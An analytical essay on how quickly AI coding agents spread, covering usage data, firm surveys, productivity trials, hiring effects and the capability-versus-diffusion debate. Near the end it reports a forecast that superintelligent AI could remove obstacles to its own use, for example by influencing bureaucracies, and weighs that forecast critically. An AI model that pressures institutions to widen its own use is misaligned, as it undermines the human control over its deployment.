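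Claude Code accounts for 87% of the credited commits. In JetBrains' survey, it had only about twice as many users as GitHub Copilot, so the most likely explanation is that its commits include a credit line more often. If so, a developer who switches to Claude Code from a tool that doesn't add one raises the count without using AI more. These problems are unlikely to explain a twentyfold rise, but they make the count a poor measure of how much more developers relied on agents.

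### OpenAI's study of Codex

OpenAI's own records are the most detailed data on how heavily people use an agent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. The researchers all worked for OpenAI as employees or contractors. They compared Codex with ChatGPT by counting output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes.

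| Type of account | Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of output tokens | Codex users who never ran two agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | under 1% | 16.5% | 63.9% |
| Organisational | 17.3% | 63.3% | 67.4% |
| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8% | 10.7% |

Codex's share of tokens is much larger than its share of users because a few people use it very heavily. The average engineer with an organisational account produced 26.8% of their tokens with Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of these engineers' combined tokens. For example, if nine engineers each produce a million tokens in ChatGPT and one produces 100 million in Codex, the average engineer's Codex share is 10%, but Codex's share of the total is 92%.

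Token counts are also an imperfect measure of work. Virtualization Review's *Codex Study Points to Work's Agentic AI Future* (2026) notes that token use is not the same as completed work or economic value. An agent that tries five fixes before finding the right one uses more tokens than one that succeeds immediately.

Johnston and colleagues also estimated the size of users' requests, using an AI classifier to assess how long each task in a sample would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The increase from the start of 2026 was nearly tenfold.

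This measure would rise if people sent more requests, even if the requests were no larger. If one request in a thousand were that large, someone who sent 21 a month would have a 2.1% chance of making one. Raising that chance to 25.6% would take almost 300 requests a month. Heavier use could therefore explain part of the increase, but probably not most of it. The sample covers 0.1% of individual accounts and includes only people who let OpenAI train on their data. A request for a day's work also doesn't prove that the agent completed it.

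OpenAI's staff are an extreme case because they have no usage limits, know the models well, and share instructions with one another. On 11 June, the median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours, while the top 1% ran about 71 hours of agent work, the equivalent of three agents working around the clock.

### Do agents work at weekends?

Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. Agents working largely on their own would also work on Sundays. But among customers of Ramp, an American corporate card provider, Sunday's share of AI tokens used fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card payments (6.5%). If use were spread evenly over the week, each day's share would be 14.3%.

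There is good evidence that employees start the work but weaker evidence that they supervise it, because an agent that runs unattended for six hours on a Tuesday looks the same in these data as one that someone watches. The total could also include some round-the-clock use. If only 5% of tokens from staff-driven use fell on Sundays, constantly running agents could account for about 14% of all tokens, given the overall Sunday share of 6.3%.

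### Why surveys of firms disagree

Researchers who ask about firms' AI use get estimates from 25% to 78%, mostly because they count different things. Suppose one firm has 1,000 employees, of whom 400 use AI, and nine other firms have ten employees each and don't use it. Then 10% of firms and 37% of workers use AI, and 92% of workers are employed by a firm that uses it.

| Source | Latest figure | What it counts | Likely bias |
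|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | 25.0% (November 2026) | American firms, each counted once | Gives most weight to very small firms; some respondents don't know |
| Survey of workers | 41% (November 2025) | Workers who use generative AI in their job | Includes light and occasional use |
| Survey of executives | 78% (November 2025) | Workers whose firm uses any AI | Counts everyone at a firm where a few people use it |
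| Ramp's payment records | 56.8% (October 2026) | Ramp's customers that pay for AI | Customers are not typical firms; free tools don't count |

The Census figure comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reproduces the official series. The two survey figures come from Allen, and Ramp's figure comes from its *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) explains that Ramp's records also leave out AI features built into other software.

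Allen thinks the surveys disagree mainly because they use different samples and count different things. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only 27% of the workers, and large firms use AI more. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* reports that a Census study found 18% of firms using AI around the start of 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting therefore closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap between the unweighted Census figure and the executives' 78%.

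Differences in question wording and in who responds probably explain much of the rest. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", a wording meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). It now asks about any business function, but firms may still think the question covers only substantial use. Allen adds that executives may feel pressure to say their firm uses AI.

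All four sources cover AI in general, and figures for coding agents alone are scarcer. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses, and The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* reports that 19% of those users had AI coding tools, which is about one in six of the businesses surveyed. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026) reports that 31% of the larger organisations in McKinsey's 2026 survey were extending coding agents across the whole enterprise, compared with about 20% of all respondents. Neither sample represents firms in general.

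### The stall of late 2025

In November 2025 several of these series seemed to show that businesses were losing interest. An article in Mint estimated that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work, on the old Census question, had fallen by one percentage point to 11%. In a survey of workers, use of generative AI had fallen from 46% in June to 37% in September. Suggested causes included economic uncertainty, disappointing returns and middle managers who quietly dropped projects. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* found no growth that month either.

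The evidence for a stall was mixed even then. Mint cited another survey of workers in which daily use barely rose, from 12.1% in August 2024 to 12.6% a year later. In the same survey, Allen found that daily use rose by about a third in the year to November 2025, from roughly 9% to 12%. If the two calculations cover the same population, the apparent growth depends mainly on the starting month. Allen also found that the share of workers using generative AI at all grew faster in the quarter to November than in any earlier quarter of the survey.

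By late 2026 both the Census and the payment series had resumed their growth.

| Measure | Autumn 2025 | Winter | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI (Census) | 17.3% (November) | 18.2% (February) | 19.5% (May) | 25.0% (November) |
| Ramp customers paying for any AI | 44.8% (October) | 46.8% (January) | just over 50% (April) | 56.8% (October) |
| Ramp customers paying Anthropic | 14.3% (October) | 19.5% (January) | 34.4% (April) | 44.8% (October) |

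The earlier Ramp figures come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, Kharazian's *Anthropic's breakout month*, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*. Ramp first reported Anthropic's share for October 2025 as 14.3% and OpenAI's as 35.8%, but Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) quotes Ramp's figures for that month as 16.6% and 40.6%. Ramp seems to have revised the series upwards, so part of the rise in the table probably comes from the revision.

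The Census Bureau changed its wording again in October 2026, when an executive order made it replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share of firms answering yes went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%, so the new name had no obvious effect. Willison also found that use rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October among firms with at least 250 employees, the group whose apparent decline in use had caused the most alarm in 2025.

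### Who pays, and how much

Spending is far more concentrated than adoption. In October 2026 the top 1% of Ramp's customers spent a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spent $16.32. Ramp estimates that this 1% provides 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses. Most of these firms are venture-backed start-ups in technology, finance and technical services. Some may resell AI inside their own products, in which case their bills overstate their own use.

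Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, so coding's lead has begun to shrink, though it is still very large.

Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its release, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. Anthropic earned more than this from coding, because developers also use its models through other companies' tools. The Economist quotes an estimate that coding brought in over half of Anthropic's and OpenAI's recurring revenue, which includes those sales but doesn't show each company's share. Adding the $6 billion earned by coding start-ups to these revenues would count some money twice, since the start-ups pay AI companies for models.

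Anthropic's revenue depends heavily on how much its customers use its models. Freedom Bunker, citing the company's stock-market filing, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $13.1 billion came from customers who pay by the token. If those customers use fewer tokens, or the price per token falls, this revenue drops immediately, even if no customer leaves.

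### When the budget runs out

Newcomer's *‘Tokenmaxxing’ Starts to Fade as Companies Eye Agentic Coding Costs* describes technology companies that used up their budgets for coding agents in the first half of 2026 and then began asking what they had gained from the spending. Salesforce's first token budget was far too small. By May, Uber had spent its entire 2026 AI budget on Claude, according to the newsletter item *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption*.

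Token spending by Ramp's customers rose 42% in July, then only 1.5% across August and September. In October, AI spending rose 1.65%, but the average price per token fell 21%. If both figures cover the same purchases, customers used about 29% more tokens that month (1.0165 / 0.79 ≈ 1.29). A forecaster who tracked only spending would have missed most of that growth.

Fixed budgets would produce this pattern. A firm that budgets $1,000 a month gets 100 million tokens at $10 per million and 127 million at $7.90. Staff moving simple jobs to cheaper models would also produce it, and the totals don't show which happened. The difference matters for a forecast because a firm limited by its budget will use more as prices fall, while a firm that has run out of suitable work may pay less.

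### Did use jump when models improved?

The winter of 2025–26 is a useful test, because agents improved a lot in a few months. METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February. If capability were the main constraint, use should have jumped soon afterwards.

The share of developers using Claude Code doubled between January and the summer, and Codex gained users even faster. The share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic more than doubled between October and April. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the usefulness and popularity of coding agents might have changed even more than METR's results did.

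Firms in general responded much less. The Census figure rose by less than one point between mid-November and late February. Between October and April, the share of Ramp's customers paying for any AI rose by about five points, while the share paying Anthropic rose by 20, so most of Anthropic's new customers were probably firms that already paid for AI. Many kept their old supplier. Kharazian found that 16% of firms paid both OpenAI and Anthropic by January, twice the share of a year earlier. The Census figure sped up only later, rising 2.2 points in the 24 weeks to early May and 5.1 points in the next 22 weeks.

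Other things changed at the same time as the models. OpenAI released Codex apps for macOS and Windows and opened Codex to people on its free and cheapest plans. The share of developers who had heard of Codex rose from 27% in January to 65% by the summer, and developers have to know about a tool before they can adopt it. Ramp wrote, about the flat figures for November 2025, that another rapid rise would require better models or firms learning from early adopters how to use them. Both probably happened, so the later growth doesn't show which mattered more.

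The best evidence that better models were not enough to spread the use of coding agents comes from OpenAI's own legal and recruiting departments. Johnston and colleagues report that in January 2026, Codex produced more than half of the AI output of the company's engineers but almost none of the output in legal and recruiting. Codex's share in those two departments rose to about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month, while the company was running training sessions and improving the tool. At other organisations, to which OpenAI sold access to the same product, the average legal user still produced only 1.9% of their tokens with Codex.

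## Does wider use lead to more software, fewer jobs or changed purchases?

Developers who use coding agents write much more code, but their output of finished software rises far less. So far, researchers have found little or no increase in the work that firms complete. American investment data show no shift from buying software to building it. The clearest effect on jobs is slower hiring, especially of young workers, rather than mass layoffs.

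### METR's trials of individual speed

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Because the assignment was random, a large difference in average time was probably due to AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

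The trial tested tools from February to June 2025, so its results can't be used to judge current agents. But it showed that developers' own estimates of how much AI helps them can be unreliable, which is a problem for every survey on the subject.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time AI seemed to help. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include no effect. When METR published these figures in February 2026, it warned that they were probably a bad measure of the real effect.

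The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more people to refuse.

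For example, suppose AI halves the time for 40 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%. If the developer keeps 20 of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial will show a saving of only 12.5%.

Agents that run in parallel cause a different error. Suppose three tasks would take a developer 90 minutes each by hand, or four and a half hours in total. If the developer gives all three to agents at once and each takes two hours, the time per task has gone up, but the whole batch is finished in less than half the time.

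*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's view that the missing tasks would have raised the estimate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up. That is probably right, but the trial can't show by how much.

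Surveys give much higher figures. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. Making a chart in one hour instead of ten is a tenfold speedup, but it adds little value if nobody needed the chart.

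Looking back, the respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial had different participants and measured speed rather than value, but the contrast is a reason to discount the respondents' estimates. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured effects, gave lower estimates than any other group.

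METR has considered assigning each developer, instead of each task, to work with or without AI. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but even fewer would agree to take part.

### Completed work at 718 firms

Company records avoid the recruitment problem because nobody has to give up AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses about 300 million work events, including code changes, project tasks and calendar entries, from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The data come from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams.

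The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare those that had just adopted with those that had not yet, a design called staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose a firm goes from 100 pull requests a week to 130 after adopting agents, while similar firms without agents go from 100 to 107. The estimated effect is 23 pull requests a week, because the firm would probably have gained the other seven anyway.

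Comparing early and late adopters works only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long a firm's security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take, which should have little to do with its growth.

Agents increased lines of code by an estimated 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. For older AI assistants, which suggest code as people type or answer questions in a chat, the estimates were 12%, 9% and 5%, and only the one for commits was statistically significant.

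Completed work rose much less than pull requests, which rose 23%. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and larger projects that firms marked as finished in Jira, a program for tracking work. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were too small to distinguish from zero. The data rule out a rise of more than 12%, about half the gain in pull requests. The researchers also estimated how long each task should take and found no change in the average, so the tasks do not seem to have become larger.

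The missing output seems to have been held up in code review. After firms adopted agents, reviewers had more changes to check. Reviews also took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

Some of this may be temporary. Coding agents became widely available only in 2025, so the study could follow even the earliest adopters for little more than a year. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the largest gains took about ten months to appear.

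### Gains shrink from code to releases

Demirer and colleagues tracked the same loss through more stages for individual developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a developer who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in 2025 may have been using AI privately.

People may also adopt new tools just before a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. To check, the researchers ran the same analysis on GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features. Subscribers' activity jumped at first but soon returned to normal, whereas the gains from AI tools lasted for at least 30 weeks.

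The table shows the estimated increase at each stage for autocomplete and for agents that work under a developer's supervision.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Limit for a tool that only writes code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | none |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 59% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 26% | 14% |
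| Releases | 10% | 20% | 9% |

The last column follows from the researchers' model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, so extra code is of little use without extra people to deal with it. If the output of one stage is multiplied by *A* and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage is multiplied by:

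(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

With unlimited code, *A*⁻³ falls to zero and the formula gives 1.59, a gain of 59%. Applying the formula again at each later stage limits the gain in releases to 9%.

Demirer and colleagues fitted their model to the autocomplete figures, so the first and last columns should be similar. The agents' figures are more informative. They are above the limit at every stage and double it for releases, which suggests that agents already help with work beyond writing code. The researchers expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as tools take over more of the later stages. They also call their model highly stylized, so the limits are rough.

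These gains are much larger than those Chen and Stratton found. One reason is that they count everyone at a firm that adopts a tool, including staff who never use it. Another is that busy developers gain less. Supervised agents increased commits by 217% among the least active quarter of Demirer and colleagues' developers, but by 62% among the most active quarter. The lower figures are probably the better guide for a forecast about firms with full-time programmers.

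Developers are also releasing more apps, although total use of new apps has not risen. They released roughly 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings three months after release rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

The researchers can't tell whether the additional apps are worse or whether users have too little time to discover them. Their conclusion that the extra apps are mostly invisible to users may be slightly too strong. The number of new apps that find at least a small audience may have risen even though the share has fallen, because 14% of 100,000 apps is more than 21% of 40,000.

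### If coding is 40% of the work

A large gain in coding speed can have a modest effect on delivery because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a new feature takes 100 hours, with 40 spent on coding, 20 on review, and 40 on planning, testing and release. If an agent makes coding five times faster and the other work takes as long as before, the feature still takes 68 hours.

| Hours per feature | Before | Faster coding | Review grows by half | Review doubles |
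|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Review | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Everything else | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 68 | 78 | 88 |
| Time saved | | 32% | 22% | 12% |

Total time falls by 32% if review time stays the same, but by only 12% if review time doubles. Even an agent that wrote code instantly could save at most 40% of the total time if everything else took as long as before.

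If coding is a share *s* of the work and becomes *k* times faster, the share of total time saved is *s* × (1 − 1/*k*). The saving therefore depends heavily on *s*. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a 2019 review of earlier studies in which coding took between 9% and 61% of developers' time. Coding five times faster would save 7% of total time at the low end and 49% at the high end.

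The calculation also assumes that people can move to wherever they are needed. A team with 1,000 hours a week could deliver ten features when each took 100 hours, and could deliver almost 15 at 68 hours each. But if each feature takes 20 hours to review, and the members who know the code well enough to review it have only 200 hours a week between them, the team can still deliver only ten. If each review then takes 30 hours, the team delivers fewer than seven, even though it writes code faster than before. Chen and Stratton found no fall in output, so the firms they studied presumably found more time for reviewing.

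### More packages, but no national shift from buying to building

Cheaper coding could also change what firms buy. Malo and colleagues first checked whether people were building more software, using data from registries where programmers download packages of reusable code. On crates.io, the registry for the programming language Rust, the number of new packages grew by 39% a year before ChatGPT, 19% a year between its release and February 2025, and 123% a year after that. On PyPI, the registry for Python, the growth rates for the same periods were 26%, 1% and 23%.

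Growth in the Rust figures has accelerated, while growth in the Python figures has only returned to its earlier rate. The best-fitting date for the change also differs between registries, and spam or new registry rules could have affected the counts. The timing is consistent with coding agents causing the change but doesn't establish that they did. The twentyfold rise in commits that credit an AI tool is more direct evidence that agents write some of this code.

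A growing share of new projects also competes with commercial products. Projects whose developers describe them as an "open source alternative" rose from 3.3 per 100,000 new GitHub projects in 2022 to 11.9 in the latest year. Few have displaced the original. On Homebrew, an installer for Mac software, the note-taking program AppFlowy had 2.4% as many installs as Notion, the product it imitates. Bruno, a tool for testing connections between programs, had 54% as many installs as its commercial rival, Postman. But Bruno is older than ChatGPT, and Postman's installs more than doubled between 2019 and 2026.

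Surveys are the best evidence that some purchases have changed. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, conducted in May and June 2026, in which 32% said coding agents had led their organisation to forgo a purchase. The question doesn't distinguish between a firm that skipped one small add-on and a firm that replaced its accounting system, so the amount of spending involved is unknown.

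In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, only 18.6% of the 13,338 respondents who described what they were building in-house said they were replacing paid vendors. Far more were writing small scripts or tools for their own team. Much of what firms build may therefore be software they would never have bought.

In the US national accounts, software that firms build for themselves fell from 14.0% of software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while the share of purchased packages rose. This is good evidence against a large shift in spending up to 2025, but a change in what firms build might not show up in the accounts.

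Statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers. If a firm pays ten developers a total of $1.5 million a year and agents let them build twice as much, the accounts still record $1.5 million. If an accountant builds a small tool in an afternoon, the accounts may not record it as software at all. Cancelled subscriptions reduce purchases, but growth in other purchases can offset the drop, and the accounts don't separately record purchases that firms decide not to make. The annual figures also end in 2025, before much of the growth in agent use.

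A change may appear sooner in small one-off jobs. In its latest reported quarter, the freelance marketplace Fiverr had 21.9% fewer active buyers than a year earlier, and its management partly blamed AI. Upwork, a larger competitor, lost only 4.1% of its clients. Both sites sell many services besides programming, so their results are weak evidence about software.

### Can deciding and delivering protect programmers' jobs?

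Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI will not cause mass layoffs of software engineers, however capable it becomes. They divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering a result that someone has checked and will take responsibility for. In their view, AI has already shortened most of the building stage, so making that stage instant and perfect would change little.

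Narayanan and Kapoor expect the other two parts, decisions and delivery, to resist automation even if models are capable. Once AI can make a certain decision well, every competitor can use it to make the same decision, so human judgment becomes valuable for the harder decisions that remain. Delivery needs people because customers, courts and regulators want a person to be accountable. They compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

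They also examined layoffs that executives had attributed to AI and found other causes in each case. The payments company Block, for example, had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that file mass-layoff notices whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only one had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons not to report AI as a cause, but these filings are hard to reconcile with AI having replaced large numbers of workers unnoticed.

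The best reply is that jobs can disappear even if people still do all the deciding and delivering. In the worked example, a feature that took 100 hours now takes 68. A firm that wants the same number of features needs 32% fewer hours, even though no agent has taken over planning or review. To keep everyone as busy, it would have to build 47% more features (100/68 ≈ 1.47).

The argument therefore depends mainly on demand. Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand to grow enough, and history supports this, since the number of American programmers rose from almost none in 1950 to millions while software became far cheaper to make. Use of new apps has stayed flat, which is a reason for some doubt, but that measure excludes the software that firms build for themselves.

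There is also reason to doubt Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that delivery will resist automation. The agents in Demirer and colleagues' study have already raised output at later stages by more than a tool that only wrote code could. A person may still have to be accountable for software, but one person might be able to answer for much more of it. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely partly on societies choosing to keep people in control, which is a reasonable policy to recommend, but societies may not adopt it.

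### Hiring slows before employment falls

As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, layoffs are a poor measure of any early effect on jobs. A firm that needs fewer programmers can stop replacing those who leave, which is cheaper than firing people and keeps the staff who know the code.

The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), a study of 5,425 large firms that managed their code on GitHub's business platform. Each firm's contract had a review date, set before GitHub launched the business version of its Copilot assistant in January 2023. The reviews gave GitHub a chance to sell Copilot, so firms with earlier dates tended to adopt it sooner, for a reason unrelated to their growth.

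A review raised the share of firms using Copilot by 19 percentage points within a year and lowered technical hiring by about 8% on average. If the whole fall occurred at firms that adopted Copilot because of the review, their hiring fell by about 36%. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by 45%, while departures did not detectably change.

The 36% estimate has a very wide interval, from 3% to 65%. The method also assumes that the reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, which would be wrong if firms used the reviews to cut budgets or buy other tools. However, the design addresses a serious problem with simpler comparisons. Firms that adopted Copilot had 1.8% more software engineers afterwards, but Raymond and Dillon found that these firms were already growing before they adopted it.

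The same problem could affect Chen and Stratton, who found no significant change in employment. If growing firms adopt AI earlier, comparing early and late adopters will hide some job losses. Even without this problem, the two results are compatible. If a firm normally hires 15% of its engineers each year and cuts hiring by 36%, it has about 5% fewer engineers after a year than it would have had. Chen and Stratton could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8% in engineering staff.

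National data also show that the number of Americans in programming-intensive jobs is still rising, but more slowly than before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, find that annual growth is about three percentage points lower, after allowing for slower growth in the industries that employ these workers. AI is unlikely to explain all of the slowdown, because it began around late 2022, when coding tools could do little more than complete lines. Malo and colleagues also note that most of the fall in developer job postings came even earlier.

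*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of Americans up to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and risen by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among older workers, and there were no widespread losses in total employment.

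Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, so it isn't specifically a result of coding tools.

### How long employment effects take in Denmark

A Danish study gives the best indication of how long such effects take to build up. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, matched an official survey of firms' technology use with monthly records of every wage payment in the country. Denmark kept asking firms about AI in 2022, when the European Union's survey dropped the question, so the economists could identify firms that first used AI in 2023. They then compared each firm's employment with its trend in 2021 and 2022.

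Before 2023, employment at adopters and non-adopters followed its earlier trend equally closely. A gap then opened and widened steadily. Relative to non-adopters, adopters' employment was 6% below its expected level after two years and 11% below by late 2025. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, because they hired fewer people rather than because more people left. Adopters' employment was about 25% below trend in occupations exposed to AI, compared with 7% in other occupations.

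The survey covers AI in general, not coding agents. The firms that adopted AI may have been planning to hire fewer people anyway, so Bonin and colleagues don't present the gap as an effect of AI alone. If firms that adopted coding agents in early 2026 followed the same schedule, they would be 6% below trend in early 2028. The effect could come sooner, because agents can do far more than the chatbots of 2023. The tools also improved while the Danish gap was growing, so the study can't show how much of that growth came from firms adjusting slowly and how much from AI getting better.

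After nearly three years, the gap is still too small to show up in total Danish employment, because the adopters that shrank employ too few people. Industries exposed to AI have lost jobs, but by the study's estimate, firms that adopted AI account for only about a quarter of that pattern. The rest arises because those industries contain more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI.

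## Is the larger uncertainty when capability arrives or how fast it spreads?

Use of coding agents might grow slowly over the next few years because the agents aren't good enough for much of the work, or because firms are slow to use agents that are. The AI Futures Project expects capability to determine how fast use grows, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to determine it, however good the models become. Each view has several premises, and the record of coding agents bears on most of them.

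### The timing view

The argument that capability is the larger uncertainty starts from the claim that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads, so the caution of hospitals and courts matters little. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) counts AI companies among the boldest, because they face little regulation, know the models well and have no particular obstacle to using the latest ones. In this argument, their use of AI speeds up AI research until it produces superintelligence, which could then remove obstacles to the use of AI, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

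OpenAI's figures support the claim that AI companies adopt first. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*, nearly 98% of its employees used Codex by June 2026, up from roughly 40% in August 2025. Johnston and colleagues found much lower use among outside customers. OpenAI sells the product and took these measurements itself, but it has little reason to understate its customers' use. Buteau, summarising the study, notes that OpenAI's employees have direct contact with Codex's developers, which few customers have.

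AI companies have been slower to let agents work without supervision. Google DeepMind's staff still hand few code changes entirely to agents, and Anthropic's staff still use AI mainly as an assistant. These companies have the newest models and skilled users, so either the agents don't yet deserve more trust or even these users need time to learn how much to trust them.

Evidence has grown that internal use of coding models speeds up research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in a February 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the models sped up work by 15% to 20% overall, compared with about 5% six months earlier. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred a 70% speed-up from METR's study of Anthropic, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. If the two estimates are comparable, the gain roughly quadrupled in nine months. Amodei's figure was a guess and METR's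 study relied on redacted evidence, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

Nobody can yet test whether superintelligent systems would remove the obstacles to their own use. The nearest evidence from coding agents counts slightly against this. OpenAI's legal staff adopted Codex while the company was training them to use it and improving the tool, but legal staff elsewhere barely used it. Those agents were far weaker than superintelligent systems would be, so the evidence doesn't rule it out, but a forecaster who expects the obstacles to disappear has no precedent for it.

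Even if AI companies automate their research, most other firms might keep using agents much as before. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation with Narayanan, Cotra explains that he is asking when AI will reach the most cautious adopters, while she is asking where its first explosive effects will occur. The claim about the boldest users answers Cotra's question, but forecasting how many firms will use coding agents also requires the claim about removing obstacles, which has the least evidence behind it.

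### The diffusion view

In a September 2025 guide to their argument, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe speed limits at every stage between a new capability and its effects, from building products to changing laws. Many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so technical improvements can't remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the effects to come slowly even if capabilities advance rapidly, so they found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had won them new supporters.

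One of their examples is ChatGPT's reasoning models. Nearly a year after OpenAI released the first one, less than 1% of users ran one on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began switching to reasoning automatically. The example supports their distinction between a model and a product, but it also shows that a single update can end a long delay. A forecaster needs to know what causes a delay, because a confusing menu is much easier to fix than an unclear liability rule.

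Safety requirements are harder to change. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a review of about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, most of which still use decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a hospital tool for detecting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases. AI Futures Project replies that an institution has to buy and approve such tools, whereas anyone can consult a chatbot. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

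The guide in AI as Normal Technology answers that most AI use in risky professions is mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The surveys evidently asked about different things, and neither shows how much doctors relied on the answers.

Programming shows the same split between personal use and institutional change. Developers can often install an agent without much help from their employer, which helps explain why agents spread so quickly among them. But a bank may require a colleague to approve any code for its payment system. Completed work also hardly rose at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. The AI Futures Project seems right about how quickly people start using a tool, but Narayanan and Kapoor also seem right that the tool changes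 what employers deliver much more slowly.

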